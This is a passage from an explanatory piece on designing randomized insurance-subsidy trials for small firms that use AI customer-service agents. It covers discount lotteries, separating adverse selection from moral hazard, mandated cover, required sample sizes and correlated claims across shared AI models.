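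A lower price would also attract firms that never had the subsidy. Uptake might then rise equally in both groups, and the measured persistent effect would be zero even though the trial had clearly helped. The sponsor should therefore also report how the full price changed. It could make the subsidy conditional on publishing the claims data, so that competing insurers can use them.

There are several reasons why the price might not fall:

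- **The wrong firms.** If safer firms joined only for the discount and then left, claims from the whole trial would understate the cost of insuring those that stayed. The insurer needs to know what each firm had agreed to pay.
- **A few very large claims.** Thirty claims may be enough to estimate how often claims occur, but not their average cost if one of them is for $5 million.
- **Shared failures.** In Xu and colleagues' simulation, accurate prices for each customer did not keep the insurer solvent. Adding a heavy charge for very bad outcomes raised its solvency rate from 4.5% to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover. A few quiet years of claims would not remove the need for that charge.

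The data could also show that the risk is higher than the insurer thought. And some firms would refuse even a fair price, like the $2 million firm that can't lose more than it owns.

### A trial for small deployers

The illustrative trial below uses invented prices and is for small firms whose AI agents deal with customers. The full premium is $1,000 a year. A lottery assigns each firm to one of four groups.

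| Group | Price offered in year 1 | Price paid in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Price in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never subsidised | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Surprise discount | $1,000 | $200 | $500 or $1,000, by lottery | $1,000 |
| Advertised discount | $200 | $200 | $500 or $1,000, by lottery | $1,000 |
| Required to insure | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

To measure the persistent effect, the sponsor compares year 3 uptake in the advertised-discount and never-subsidised groups. The comparison has to include firms that turned down the first offer, because otherwise it would set keen buyers against everyone else. The second lottery shows whether raising the price in two steps keeps more firms insured than raising it all at once.

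The surprise discount comes from a consumer lending experiment in *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman 2009). A South African lender sent loan offers to 57,533 former clients at randomly chosen interest rates, and 4,348 took out a loan. After approving their applications, the lender told 41% of clients that their actual rate would be lower than the one they had accepted. Some also learned that they would keep the low rate on future loans for a year if they repaid on time.

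This made it possible to measure selection and moral hazard separately. Clients who had accepted different rates but ended up with the same one had the same reasons to repay, so any difference in default had to come from who had accepted, which is selection. Moral hazard was measured among clients who had accepted the same rate but ended up with different ones. They were alike when they applied, so any difference in default had to come from the loan terms.

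In the AI trial, firms in both discount groups pay $200 for the same policy, but one group had agreed to pay $1,000. Selection is adverse if that group makes more claims than the other, and advantageous if it makes fewer.

The surprise discount also helps to explain renewals. The never-subsidised buyers and the surprise-discount buyers all agreed to pay $1,000, but the surprise-discount buyers paid only $200. If they are less likely to renew at $1,000, the low price itself reduced renewals, because buyers anchored on $200 or because they gave less attention to cheap cover.

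To measure moral hazard, the trial should vary the deductible instead of the premium. A lower interest rate gives a borrower more reason to repay, but a premium already paid does not affect what the shop loses in an accident. Every firm could sign up for a $5,000 deductible, and a lottery could then cut it to $500 for half of them. If the firms with the lower deductible have more accidents, the extra cover has probably made them less careful. The comparison should count only losses above $5,000, since these firms will also report smaller losses that the others would not claim for.

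Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence of moral hazard. Clients who could earn cheap future loans defaulted 13–21% less than average. Promising a lower premium after a claim-free year would be the closest equivalent in insurance. The evidence for adverse selection was weaker, but the clients all had good repayment records, and Karlan and Zinman expect more hidden risk among new ones. But strangers are hard to recruit. The lender also wrote to 3,000 people on a purchased list, and one borrowed. An insurer that ran the AI trial among its existing clients would fill it more easily but might underestimate adverse selection.

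They also warn that selection can take two forms. Some firms buy because their agents are dangerous, and others because they plan to stop checking messages once they are insured. Comparing the two discount groups measures the combined effect. That is enough to set a price, but it does not show whether the insurer should inspect firms before they join or monitor them afterwards.

Firms that get a surprise discount might learn to wait for the next one. Cai and colleagues checked for this in Jiangxi and found that farmers who had unexpectedly received free insurance were no more likely than others to expect another price cut. Firms that share information online might be harder to surprise, so the sponsor should check that hidden discounts do not affect who accepts the offer.

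### The group that has to insure

A government would need legal authority to require some firms, but not similar ones, to buy insurance. It might be able to phase in the requirement by lottery, for example among firms that supply a city government. Firms subject to the requirement would have to show proof of insurance before starting work, or the trial would be another test of an unenforced mandate.

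Claims from the firms required to buy cover show what it costs to insure firms that would never buy voluntarily. Comparing these claims with those from firms that chose to buy at $1,000 would show whether voluntary buyers are riskier than average.

A trial would show whether insurance makes firms safer if it compared accidents among all firms required to insure with accidents among all never-subsidised firms, insured or not. If the firms required to insure had more accidents, moral hazard would have outweighed any help from the insurer.

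Insurance can change how much a firm does as well as how carefully it does it. Among Jiangxi households that had turned down paid insurance, free cover raised the share investing more in rice from 24% to 32%. An insured shop might similarly let its agent handle more conversations. The trial should therefore measure accidents both per firm and per 1,000 conversations.

### How many firms the trial needs

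Researchers usually choose a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% chance of finding one where none exists. For two equal groups with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of firms needed in each is about 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

| What the trial compares | Example rates | Firms needed per group |
|---|---|---|
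| Renewal at two prices, among insured firms | 40% and 30% | 350 |
| Uptake in year 3, among all firms offered cover | 10.6% and 6.7% (as in Indonesia in month 20) | 810 |
| Claims over three years, among insured firms | 3% and 2% | 3,800 |

A trial that can measure renewal well may therefore be far too small to show which firms are riskier. With 350 firms in each group, claim rates of 3% and 2% would mean about ten claims in one group and seven in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

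The 3,800 firms also have to be policyholders. If one firm in ten accepts an offer at $1,000, the insurer must make 38,000 offers to fill that group. Banerjee and colleagues planned for this in Bandung by assigning more households to the groups with smaller subsidies, where they expected fewer to enrol. Across both cities, they had only 749 enrolled households to compare, out of 5,996. They could still learn something because about half of those 749 made a claim within a year.

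Firms that leave reduce the sample further. If only 40% renew after the first year, most will never have three years of claims to count. Others will close or stop answering surveys. Asuming and colleagues had lost 21% of their respondents by the three-year survey. With the same loss, a group would have to start with about 440 firms to end with 350. At the larger size of 3,800 firms, an $800 discount per firm costs about $3 million a year for each discounted group.

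It seems sensible to design a first trial to measure uptake and renewal, and to use the claims mainly to estimate the average risk. Several countries could later combine their claims data if they used the same policy wording and definition of a claim.

### Measures that arrive before claims

Recorded incidents are much more common than claims, so the sponsor could count wrong quotes, unauthorised refunds and unsafe answers, including those that harmed nobody. If 30% of firms in one group and 20% in another had such an incident, 290 firms per group would be enough to detect the difference.

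Insured firms might report more incidents simply because their insurer asks. To keep this from skewing the comparison, the sponsor could collect logs automatically from every group and pay uninsured firms to take part. It could also send the same test questions to every shop's agent each month. This would record wrong answers, such as that a gas heater is safe in an unventilated room, whether or not the shop would have reported them.

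Risk scores calculated from the logs need similarly small samples, with about 250 firms per group enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. A better score is harder to interpret. An expert reviewer accepted 295 of 300 economic labels in Xu and colleagues' data, which suggests that the scoring rules are reasonable. But the sizes of the losses came from public incidents, and the scores were only modestly good at predicting which runs would fail. A fall in the average score would be encouraging, but an insurer shouldn't cut its prices until it has checked the scores against real claims.

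A developer may replace the model behind an agent several times during the trial. The lottery keeps comparisons between groups fair if they all get the new model at the same time, but claims from year 1 may be a poor guide to the risk in year 3. The insurer should record each change of model and each new permission a shop gives its agent. Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price agents from their logs only if the agents have a defined role with limited permissions. A trial restricted to customer-service agents would meet that condition better than one open to any use of AI.

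The sponsor could also enrol new firms every few months. If firms that joined at different times each become keener on insurance a year after joining, experience is a plausible cause. If they all become keener in the same month, a new model or a widely reported accident is a more likely cause.

Shared failures are harder to deal with, because the sample sizes above assume that one firm's claims are unrelated to another's. Suppose 3,800 firms are split equally among five AI models, and claims from firms using the same model have a correlation of only 0.01. The sample then gives about as much information on the average claim rate as 440 unrelated firms would.

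If the sponsor ran a separate lottery among the users of each model, a faulty update would affect similar numbers of firms in every group and largely cancel out of the comparison between groups. The insurer would still face all the claims, so the sponsor should decide before the trial starts who pays if thousands of firms claim in the same week. Otherwise, the insurer might withdraw and end the trial for all of them.
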